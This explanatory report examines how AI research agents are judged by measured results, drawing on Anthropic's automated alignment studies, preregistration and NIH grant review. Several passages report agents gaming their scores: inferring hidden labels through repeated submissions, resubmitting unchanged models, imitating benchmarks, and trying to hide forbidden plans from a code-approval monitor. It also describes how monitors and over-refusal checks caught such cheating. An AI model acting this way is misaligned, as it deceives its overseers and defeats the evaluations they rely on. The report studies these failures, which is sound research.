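# Judging automated research by verifiable results instead of prior justification

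## What is the difference between judging research before and after it is done?

Institutions that pay for research commonly judge it twice. A grant panel or laboratory head first reads a proposal and decides whether to fund it. Later, referees, auditors and rival laboratories examine the results. Both practices developed around human researchers, who can usually say why they expect an experiment to succeed. Research agents, meaning AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help, now do some of the same work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a team of agents that ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model under the supervision of a weaker one, without a fixed procedure to follow. Anthropic has since had Claude train other models by itself to improve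 their scores on public benchmarks for alignment failures.

Suppose such an agent requests 500 GPU-hours from its laboratory, about a day's use of twenty-one of the chips that train AI models. It plans to change the order of a small language model's training examples, and it predicts that this will raise the model's score on a mathematics test by three points. When its supervisors ask why, the agent offers a loose analogy and a few earlier runs that look only vaguely similar. Its past predictions have often been correct.

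The laboratory could refuse to run the experiment without better reasons. It would then be demanding prior justification, which is an argument made beforehand that an experiment is likely to succeed or be worth the resources it would use. Or it could run the experiment and audit the result. This audit would be an outcome check, which is any test of a finished result that does not depend on why anyone did the work.

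Experiments leave artefacts that others can inspect or run, such as code, logs, data, a trained model or a proof. An auditor can read the code for mistakes, or go further and replicate the study, repeating it with the same or new data to see whether the finding recurs. The auditor can also test the trained model on held-out data, which the researcher never sees and does not optimise against.

A researcher can optimise against a test without seeing its answers. Wen and colleagues removed the test labels from their agents' workspaces but let the agents submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Agents changed their prediction for a single example, checked whether the score rose, and so worked out the right answer. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers had not foreseen this and concluded that ideas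 from such agents need testing on entirely new datasets.

### Four things to ask for in advance

"Reasons first" can mean several different demands, and an agent that fails one of them may have no trouble with the rest.

| What the laboratory asks for | What the agent would hand over for its 500 GPU-hours | Must the agent know why the idea should work? |
|--|--|--|
| A description of what will be done | The code, the model, the dataset, the new ordering rule, the number of runs | No |
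| A statement of what will count as success | A gain of three points on a named test, averaged over five runs, against the same model trained in the usual order | No |
| An argument that it will work | Grounds for expecting the new order to help | Yes |
| An account of what could go wrong | What the run can reach, what it might damage or leak, how to stop it | No |

Strictly, only the argument that the experiment will work is prior justification. In merit review, reviewers use that argument to judge, before the work begins, whether it is likely to succeed. In hazard review, also done beforehand, they judge what harm the work could do. An experiment can be safe or dangerous whether or not it is likely to succeed, so a laboratory that drops merit review has no reason to drop hazard review too. Someone other than the agent can often write the hazard account from the description. All four are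 demands on a proposal, and they don't address the broader argument in AI safety that people should supervise an AI system's process rather than its outcomes.

### Preregistration

Human scientists already use preregistration, which requires them to describe a study and its success criterion but not to argue that the study will succeed. They commit to a design and an analysis before they see any results. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, they must specify this plan in advance, post it where others can find it, and later report every analysis they planned. The practice started in clinical trials. According to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*, some regions, including the United States, now require registration for eligible trials. The templates have fields for hypotheses, predictions, comparison groups, controls, sample size, and the method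 of blinding and randomisation.

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) base their case for preregistration on the distinction between prediction, which tests an idea against new data, and postdiction, which draws an idea from data already in hand. The usual statistical tools assume prediction. A result at p < 0.05 means that, if there were no effect, a single test would produce data at least this extreme less than 5% of the time. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 200 tests it is close to certain. Counting tests does not solve the problem, Nosek and colleagues add, because a researcher who looks at the data first may run only one test but choose it because of patterns already visible in the data.

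A research agent can try many analyses overnight, which makes the problem worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that data-analysis agents now routinely compute significance, and that the steps current systems most often omit are fixing the main comparison in advance, checking that the sample is large enough, and disclosing every test attempted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for a related problem, behavioural experiments that people run on AI agents.

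The agent with the reordered training data could preregister its experiment in a page, but it could preregister a prediction only in a limited sense. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018), a reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates two kinds of preregistration. Registering a directional prediction that follows from a theory makes clear how a hypothesis was constructed. Registering an analysis plan makes clear how the evidence was produced, and this is what limits false positives. The agent can register an analysis plan and forecast a three-point improvement, but it has no theory behind the forecast. A good result would therefore show that the new order helped in this setting, but not why.

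Preregistration has a mixed record of holding researchers to their plans. Nosek and colleagues call the theoretical case for it strong but say there is still insufficient experimental evidence that it improves reproducibility. They cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome variable. The registrations did not prevent these omissions but did let others find them. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites 16 psychology papers whose research often departed from the registered plans, and adds that strictly following a faulty plan can also produce invalid statistics. Checking what was done against what was planned should be easier when the researchers are AI agents than when they are people. Wen and colleagues kept their agents' important logs outside the agents'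 workspaces, and note that such logs record dead ends and negative results by default.

### Paying for a bet and believing its result

The laboratory must decide whether to allocate the 500 GPU-hours to the run and, afterward, whether to believe the result. People conflate these decisions when they talk about "trusting the agent." A laboratory can reasonably approve a run that will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough, and still doubt the result of a run it approved with enthusiasm.

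Philosophers of science drew a different distinction, between how someone reaches an idea and how the idea is justified. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating and may skip steps that a complete argument would need. He left its study to psychology. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies a "rational reconstruction", an orderly set of steps that would justify the conclusion. This reconstruction is more like a mathematician's published proof than the way the mathematician found it. Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, an extract from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that how an idea occurs to someone is irrelevant to its logical analysis. He judged a theory by whether its consequences survive testing, and held that even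 a theory that passes earns only temporary support, since a later test may overthrow it.

On this view, the agent's failure to explain its hunch is no evidence against the three points, provided a sound test finds them. Reichenbach's account also makes it harder to justify demanding reasons, because if a published argument is a reconstruction, the reasons in a research proposal may have little to do with what prompted the idea, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

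The word "justification" can mislead here because Reichenbach used it for whether a claim holds up, which bears on the decision to believe it, while prior justification concerns whether to run the experiment at all. His two contexts also do not correspond to before and after the research. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out that Reichenbach meant them as two accounts of the same episode, one historical and one purely epistemic, rather than as successive stages.

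Popper's account gives little help to someone who has ten untested ideas and money to test one. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, argued that this choice has its own standards, because pursuing a theory is different from accepting it. His example is Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. Laudan argued that the evidence in the 16th century did not warrant accepting the theory, and that it was more rational to accept the systems of Ptolemy or Tycho Brahe. It was still rational for the early Copernicans to work on their theory. Its later success does not show that anyone should have accepted it from the start. Laudan wanted a weaker standard for pursuit so that the standard for acceptance could stay strict.

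The decision to pursue a line of research still has to meet a standard, even if a weaker one. DiMarco and Khalifa, in *Sins of inquiry*, describe pursuit as an allocation of resources and base their account on the criticism that others can make of it. Reasons to pursue a theory need not be evidence that it is true. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, gives as examples that the theory is testable or that it suggests new experiments. According to Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that solves problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer so far. Applied to a research agent, this criterion amounts to a test of its track record.

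Fischer carries the idea over to experiments and names three things to weigh: the knowledge an experiment might yield, the chance of getting it, and the cost, which includes non-financial costs such as moral hazards. In the simplest form, an experiment is worth running when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of success, *G* the value of success and *C* the cost. If the laboratory would value a confirmed three-point gain as highly as 5,000 GPU-hours, the 500-hour run pays on average once its chance of success exceeds one in ten. A good argument is one way to estimate *p*. The agent's record on similar predictions is another, and a small pilot run is a third. Explanations matter to *G* as well, because a success that comes with a theory teaches more than one without. Fischer concedes that there is little general guidance on how to compare one gain in knowledge with another, so the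 tidy inequality hides a judgement that someone still has to make.

Deciding whether to believe the result requires evidence about the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways to get it. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation examines how the work was produced. A good record of past bets may justify the 500 GPU-hours, but it can't be used to tell whether a bug in this run's scoring code produced the three points.

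### Why the question arises now

Human researchers also act on intuition, and supervisors have long funded colleagues whose hunches they could not follow. Machine learning now produces a comparable skill called research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing conclusions from them. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) notes that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the output, as with proofs and code. It sets out to teach scientific judgement from the traces that institutions leave, without first writing a rubric for that judgement.

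*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) shows how a model can learn to judge research ideas without explanations. Each training example states a research goal, describes two competing ideas, and labels the one that performed better across a set of benchmarks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 such pairs, learned to pick winners. Because the labels don't include the reasons an idea won, the model can get better at choosing without getting better at explaining its choices. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) taught the same skill to much smaller models, which had done about as well as guessing before training.

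Some systems of this kind write out their reasons. The "Scientific Judge" in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) learns from citations, and it applies its own rubric and reasons through the comparison before choosing the better of two papers. Citations can be used to check whether its choice agreed with the verdict of other scientists, but not whether its stated reasoning was sound or whether that reasoning led to the choice.

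Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Merit reviewers who relied on those expectations would have rejected the work. One of the successful methods, which the researchers call alien, scores each training example partly by whether its label agrees with those of its neighbours in the strong model's internal representation, and trains on the better-scoring half. The researchers also question how much taste an agent needs. If taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, regardless of elegance, then trying a sufficiently diverse set of ideas might be a substitute.

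People could understand all of this work once it was finished. Wen and colleagues could follow all their agents' ideas, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. A laboratory in that position can still get an explanation afterwards, even without a convincing argument beforehand. Wen and colleagues expect that training agents on outcomes alone would lead to methods that people find hard to verify, and they suggest adding "legibility training" to keep the agents' work understandable.

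## What happened when AI researchers were judged by measured results?

In two studies published in 2026, Anthropic let research agents run experiments without first having to persuade anyone that their ideas would work. People chose a numerical measure of success and set some rules. The agents could try anything within those rules, and ideas were kept or dropped based on their scores.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

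The April study, by Wen and colleagues, was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Those labels contain many mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to outperform the weak one, ideally doing as well as if it had learned from correct labels. This is a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

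The measure was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's score, *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and *S* is its score after training on the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

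The study's main result is a comparison of the PGRs achieved by human researchers and AI agents. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their computing and model use cost about $18,000, roughly $22 per agent-hour.

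*takes on automating alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. The objection is fair, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods while nine agents could invent new ones and test them around the clock, and the study has no comparison that would separate skill from the number of experiments. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget may not care much about the difference, since it can pay for that many experiments at $22 an hour.

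Another reason to discount the 0.97 is that the agents had unlimited use of the scoring service. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set essentially a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

Better evidence comes from datasets that played no part in the search. The researchers applied two of the agents' best chat methods to mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to retune numerical settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were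 much poorer for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 on chat, well below the best. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the label using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited them poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. This one failure is weak evidence about the other methods, but the study reports no success at that scale.

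The researchers had the agents work on chat because the other two tasks were too easy to cheat on. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder or more recent questions that the researchers had set aside to test generalisation. Capping submissions did little to prevent the hacks unless the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

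### How much direction the agents needed

Wen and colleagues at first gave the agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a small trial, run the full training, analyse, repeat. The agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they followed the steps through planning and into a full run. Without the workflow, they designed a quick, small experiment to test the assumption and committed to full training only if it held.

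Choosing the ideas in advance also did badly. When the researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific proposals before any experiments began, progress was much slower. Many proposals that sounded principled did not work, and committing to them used up computing time that the agents would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. This matters for prior justification because reviewers must judge untested proposals largely by how principled they sound. The evidence is modest, though. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, and each training run took less than two hours, so each mistake wasted little time.

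The agents did not have to convince a supervisor in advance, but reasons were still useful to them, and they did a great deal of diagnosis for themselves. Wen and colleagues compare them with evolutionary search, an older technique that keeps and mutates ideas according to their scores alone. If a run fails because of a bad training setting, evolutionary search may abandon the whole line of work, while an agent can read the training logs, work out what went wrong and try again.

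A little direction at the start helped the agents. In the main experiment, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

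### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each one, they chose a small open model that showed the behaviour, and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out. Each attempt could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard, and worked for up to 48 hours. In all, they proposed 1,601 methods.

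Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. On one benchmark for hallucination, meaning claims that a source does not support, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.79 would close about half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

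The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If the method closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

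Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve, using benchmarks for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. A team of agents optimising a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before training. The agents had raised the model's score on one test but had barely reduced its tendency to obey hidden instructions.

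The study also had a capability filter, because training can make a model safer but less useful. It disqualified any method that left the model clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay wholly below the untrained model's interval. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for a method to fail. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following got worse under every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

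For each failure, the researchers used file permissions to hide one further benchmark from the agents. It tested the same underlying problem with different material. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose which leading methods to study further, so they tested the chosen ones afresh with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods reduced the behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

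Higher leaderboard scores did not always bring safer behaviour. Petri rates conversations from 1 to 10, and lower ratings are safer. On deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the averages were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement had appeared by the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether the gains stop or just slow down.

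### Descriptions frozen before the results

Before training a model, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" on its method that gave the training objective, data and settings, cited at least five related works, and explained why the method might help. The system locked the text before any result existed and published it alongside the score, so the agent could not make up a better rationale afterwards.

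Two automated monitors then read the code. One rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, and the other rejected methods whose code differed materially from the mini-paper. Any later edit to the code required a new approval. The agents had in effect preregistered each method, and neither monitor assessed whether it was likely to succeed.

Although methods were judged by their results, every agent still gave a motivation for every method, so the study did not test agents that cannot explain their choices. It does show that a laboratory can collect explanations without using them to decide what to run. The explanations are still useful later, because people can't rerun 1,601 methods but can read the descriptions of the promising ones.

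### Agents against experienced researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the first version of the report, plots the best results for each failure.

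| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed, best agent method | Gap closed, best human idea that passed the capability filter |
|--|--|--|--|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | None above zero (5 ideas) |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 51% (6 ideas) |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% | 2% (3 ideas) |
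| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% (7 ideas) |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | None above zero (4 ideas) |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% | None above zero (1 idea) |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas submitted |
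| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 12% (4 ideas) |

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. But the agents could learn from one attempt before making the next, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. Much of the agents' advantage probably came from this feedback, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had more time, resources and incentive to do better.

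The agents' figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a chart of the deception results, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans. This makes the agents' lead look larger than it was, because the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. The best human idea for deception that passed the capability filter closed 51% of the gap, and another closed 68% but failed the filter.

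Cost is less open to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid their human participants $150. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human proposal each. The agents had to implement the proposal faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that a lack of human research taste was not what limited the agents.

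Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. In a test on jailbreaks, these teams began with a wider range of approaches, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This result contrasts with the April study, where varied starting points clearly helped. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and neither isolates the cause.

The agents that weren't given a human proposal still drew on human work, because every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. The experiment therefore found no benefit from one extra idea from an expert, but it does not show that agents can do without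 human ideas.

In two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge admitted only proposals that it rated as surprising. The winning methods matched or beat those from the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. Under Petri, the method from the power-seeking run was much safer than its ordinary counterpart, but the one from the sycophancy run was worse. A reviewer who accepted or rejected ideas based only on how surprising they were would have been wrong about one of the two methods.

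### Training a stronger model

Most of these agents were training models far weaker than themselves. In an early test of the opposite case, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The checkpoint had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

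In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The scores are close, but the comparison favours the agent because it was optimising directly against the Petri audit that produced the 65%. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study, and Anthropic notes that production models can fail in other ways, such as political bias. No one tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

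Two week-long runs on larger open models show how easily a score of this kind can mislead. Twelve agents worked on each model and tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. A model can look safer on all ten by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had anticipated this and added a check for over-refusal. On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0 and was better on nine of the ten behaviours. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved over-refusal. Without the check, the highest score would have gone to a model that refused far more harmless requests.

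### How often the agents cheated

After each run in the main August study, an AI monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves code. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

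The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or select its runs more carefully.

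### Who chose the measures

In both studies, people decided what success meant before the agents began. Wen and colleagues picked a problem with a single clear score. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had benchmarks, which most alignment problems lack, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark before including it. In the first version of their report, they called the benchmarks objective, in contrast to fallible human judges. In the later version, they call them "pre-specified", which is more accurate because fallible people selected them.

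In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a research agent to build benchmarks for other research agents and revise them over ten rounds. Working alone, the agent produced a test that left almost no room to measure improvement, because Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it, already scored 98.0 out of 100.

Human direction helped most when it was detailed, which made the finished tests harder for Opus 5. One benchmark tested the ability to judge whether an author's reply resolved a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on it when a person had described the aim in a single sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written a full specification and selected the source material. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

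A low score can also mean that a test is broken, so Li and colleagues had an AI judge check whether each version was valid. The judge found that one version's supporting files gave away the answers. The evidence is still limited, because each benchmark had only ten tasks and the score of 98.0 comes from a single run in which the agent also chose the subject. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

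## How well can anyone predict which research will succeed?

The agents in Anthropic's two studies did not need a merit reviewer's approval for their ideas. Whether a reviewer would have helped depends on how well people or models can tell good ideas from bad ones before trying them. A laboratory might want reasons in advance for several purposes, but they help it choose between experiments only if judgements based on them predict results. Researchers have tested such predictions on grant applications, research ideas and individual machine-learning experiments.

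### Grant scores and later citations

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Expert panels score the applications, and each application receives a percentile rank among those the same panel reviewed that year, where lower is better. The NIH funds applications roughly in order of rank until the money runs out.

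Li and Agha (2015, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) followed 137,215 research project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013. Among grants from the same review panel and year, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 8.8% fewer papers and 19.6% fewer citations.

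Panels could have achieved this just by favouring applicants with impressive CVs, so Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, citations, degrees, earlier grants and institution. Smaller differences of 7.3% and 14.8% remained, so the panels had learned something that the CVs did not show. Their scores were most informative about exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The scores did not help to screen out work that hardly anyone would cite.

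This is evidence for merit review, but some of the panels could judge more than arguments. About 44% of the grants were renewals, and a panel reviewing a renewal can look at what the project has already produced.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant is drawn at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned clearly more citations than the rest, but scores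 between 3 and 20 separated the grants very poorly. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, zero, 17% produced no citations.

Both results can be true. Li and Agha estimated an average difference, and with 137,000 grants even a small one is easy to detect. Fang and colleagues asked how well a score sorts individual grants, whose results vary enormously. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample drew 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 14.8% drop from that average is about 43 citations, which is small compared with the spread. A slight tilt towards better projects is useful to a funder that makes thousands of awards, but it gives very little help to a panel that must choose between two good applications.

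The choice of grants and statistics matters too. Dropping every score above 20 narrows the range, which usually weakens a correlation. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy suspects that the disagreement comes partly from how each team handled citations. Fang and colleagues used raw counts, so a few very highly cited grants strongly affect the result, while Li and Agha modelled proportional differences. Clancy prefers the proportional approach for data this skewed but concludes that the scores are not very informative on either analysis. In Li and Agha's figures, a top-scoring proposal was about twice as likely to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper as one at the 10th percentile. Clancy would have expected a ratio closer to ten from really accurate reviewers.

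### The applications nobody funded

Both analyses cover only funded grants. Li and Agha had good reason to leave out rejected applicants. Money itself makes researchers more productive, so comparing the two groups would have confused the effect of the grant with the skill of the panel. But this leaves out the rejections, which are the panels' most consequential decisions. In 2013 the NIH turned down 86% of applications.

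Panels may be much better at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones. If so, the data understate what merit review contributes. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can generally tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one. Panels may also reject excellent work, particularly if they mark down risky ideas, and citation counts will not show it. Li and Agha think the NIH is unlikely to be systematically rejecting the best applications, because better scores went with higher-impact research among the funded ones, but this extrapolates from funded applications to rejected ones.

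A little evidence comes from projects that would normally have been refused funding. In 2009 an economic stimulus law gave the NIH $1.7 billion for such projects. According to Clancy's account of a study by Park, Lee and Kim (2015), normally funded projects produced 13% more papers than the stimulus projects and had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited 5% of papers, against 4% for the stimulus projects. The panels had therefore ranked the better group higher, though the difference between the groups was not large. The NIH also funded a few applications with scores worse than 50, about 1% of Li and Agha's sample. Among these, applications with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Programme officers had chosen them as exceptions, so their success reflects the officers' judgement at least as much as any failing of the panels.

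### The same ideas before and after someone tried them

A more direct test is to carry out ideas regardless of what reviewers thought of them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Expert reviewers had scored the written proposals in an earlier study.

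Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and assigned each a random idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and then wrote a short paper. A further 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

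| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the AI ideas led by a statistically significant margin on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was significant. (Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.) The firm result is that the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

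Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One found an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs that nobody had raised before. Six of the AI proposals called for evaluation by human judges, but the researchers used cheaper automatic scoring instead. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

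Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored highest beforehand scored highest afterwards. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two scores was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For the overall score, it was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, these results can't rule out moderate foresight, but they provide no evidence of it.

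Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may well propose better ideas. They may also write more attractive proposals, which would raise their scores before the research is done even if the ideas were no better.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Reviewers' scores mix several qualities together. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* studied a narrower task, predicting which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to do this, and also tested 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, on 45 pairs of ideas from published papers.

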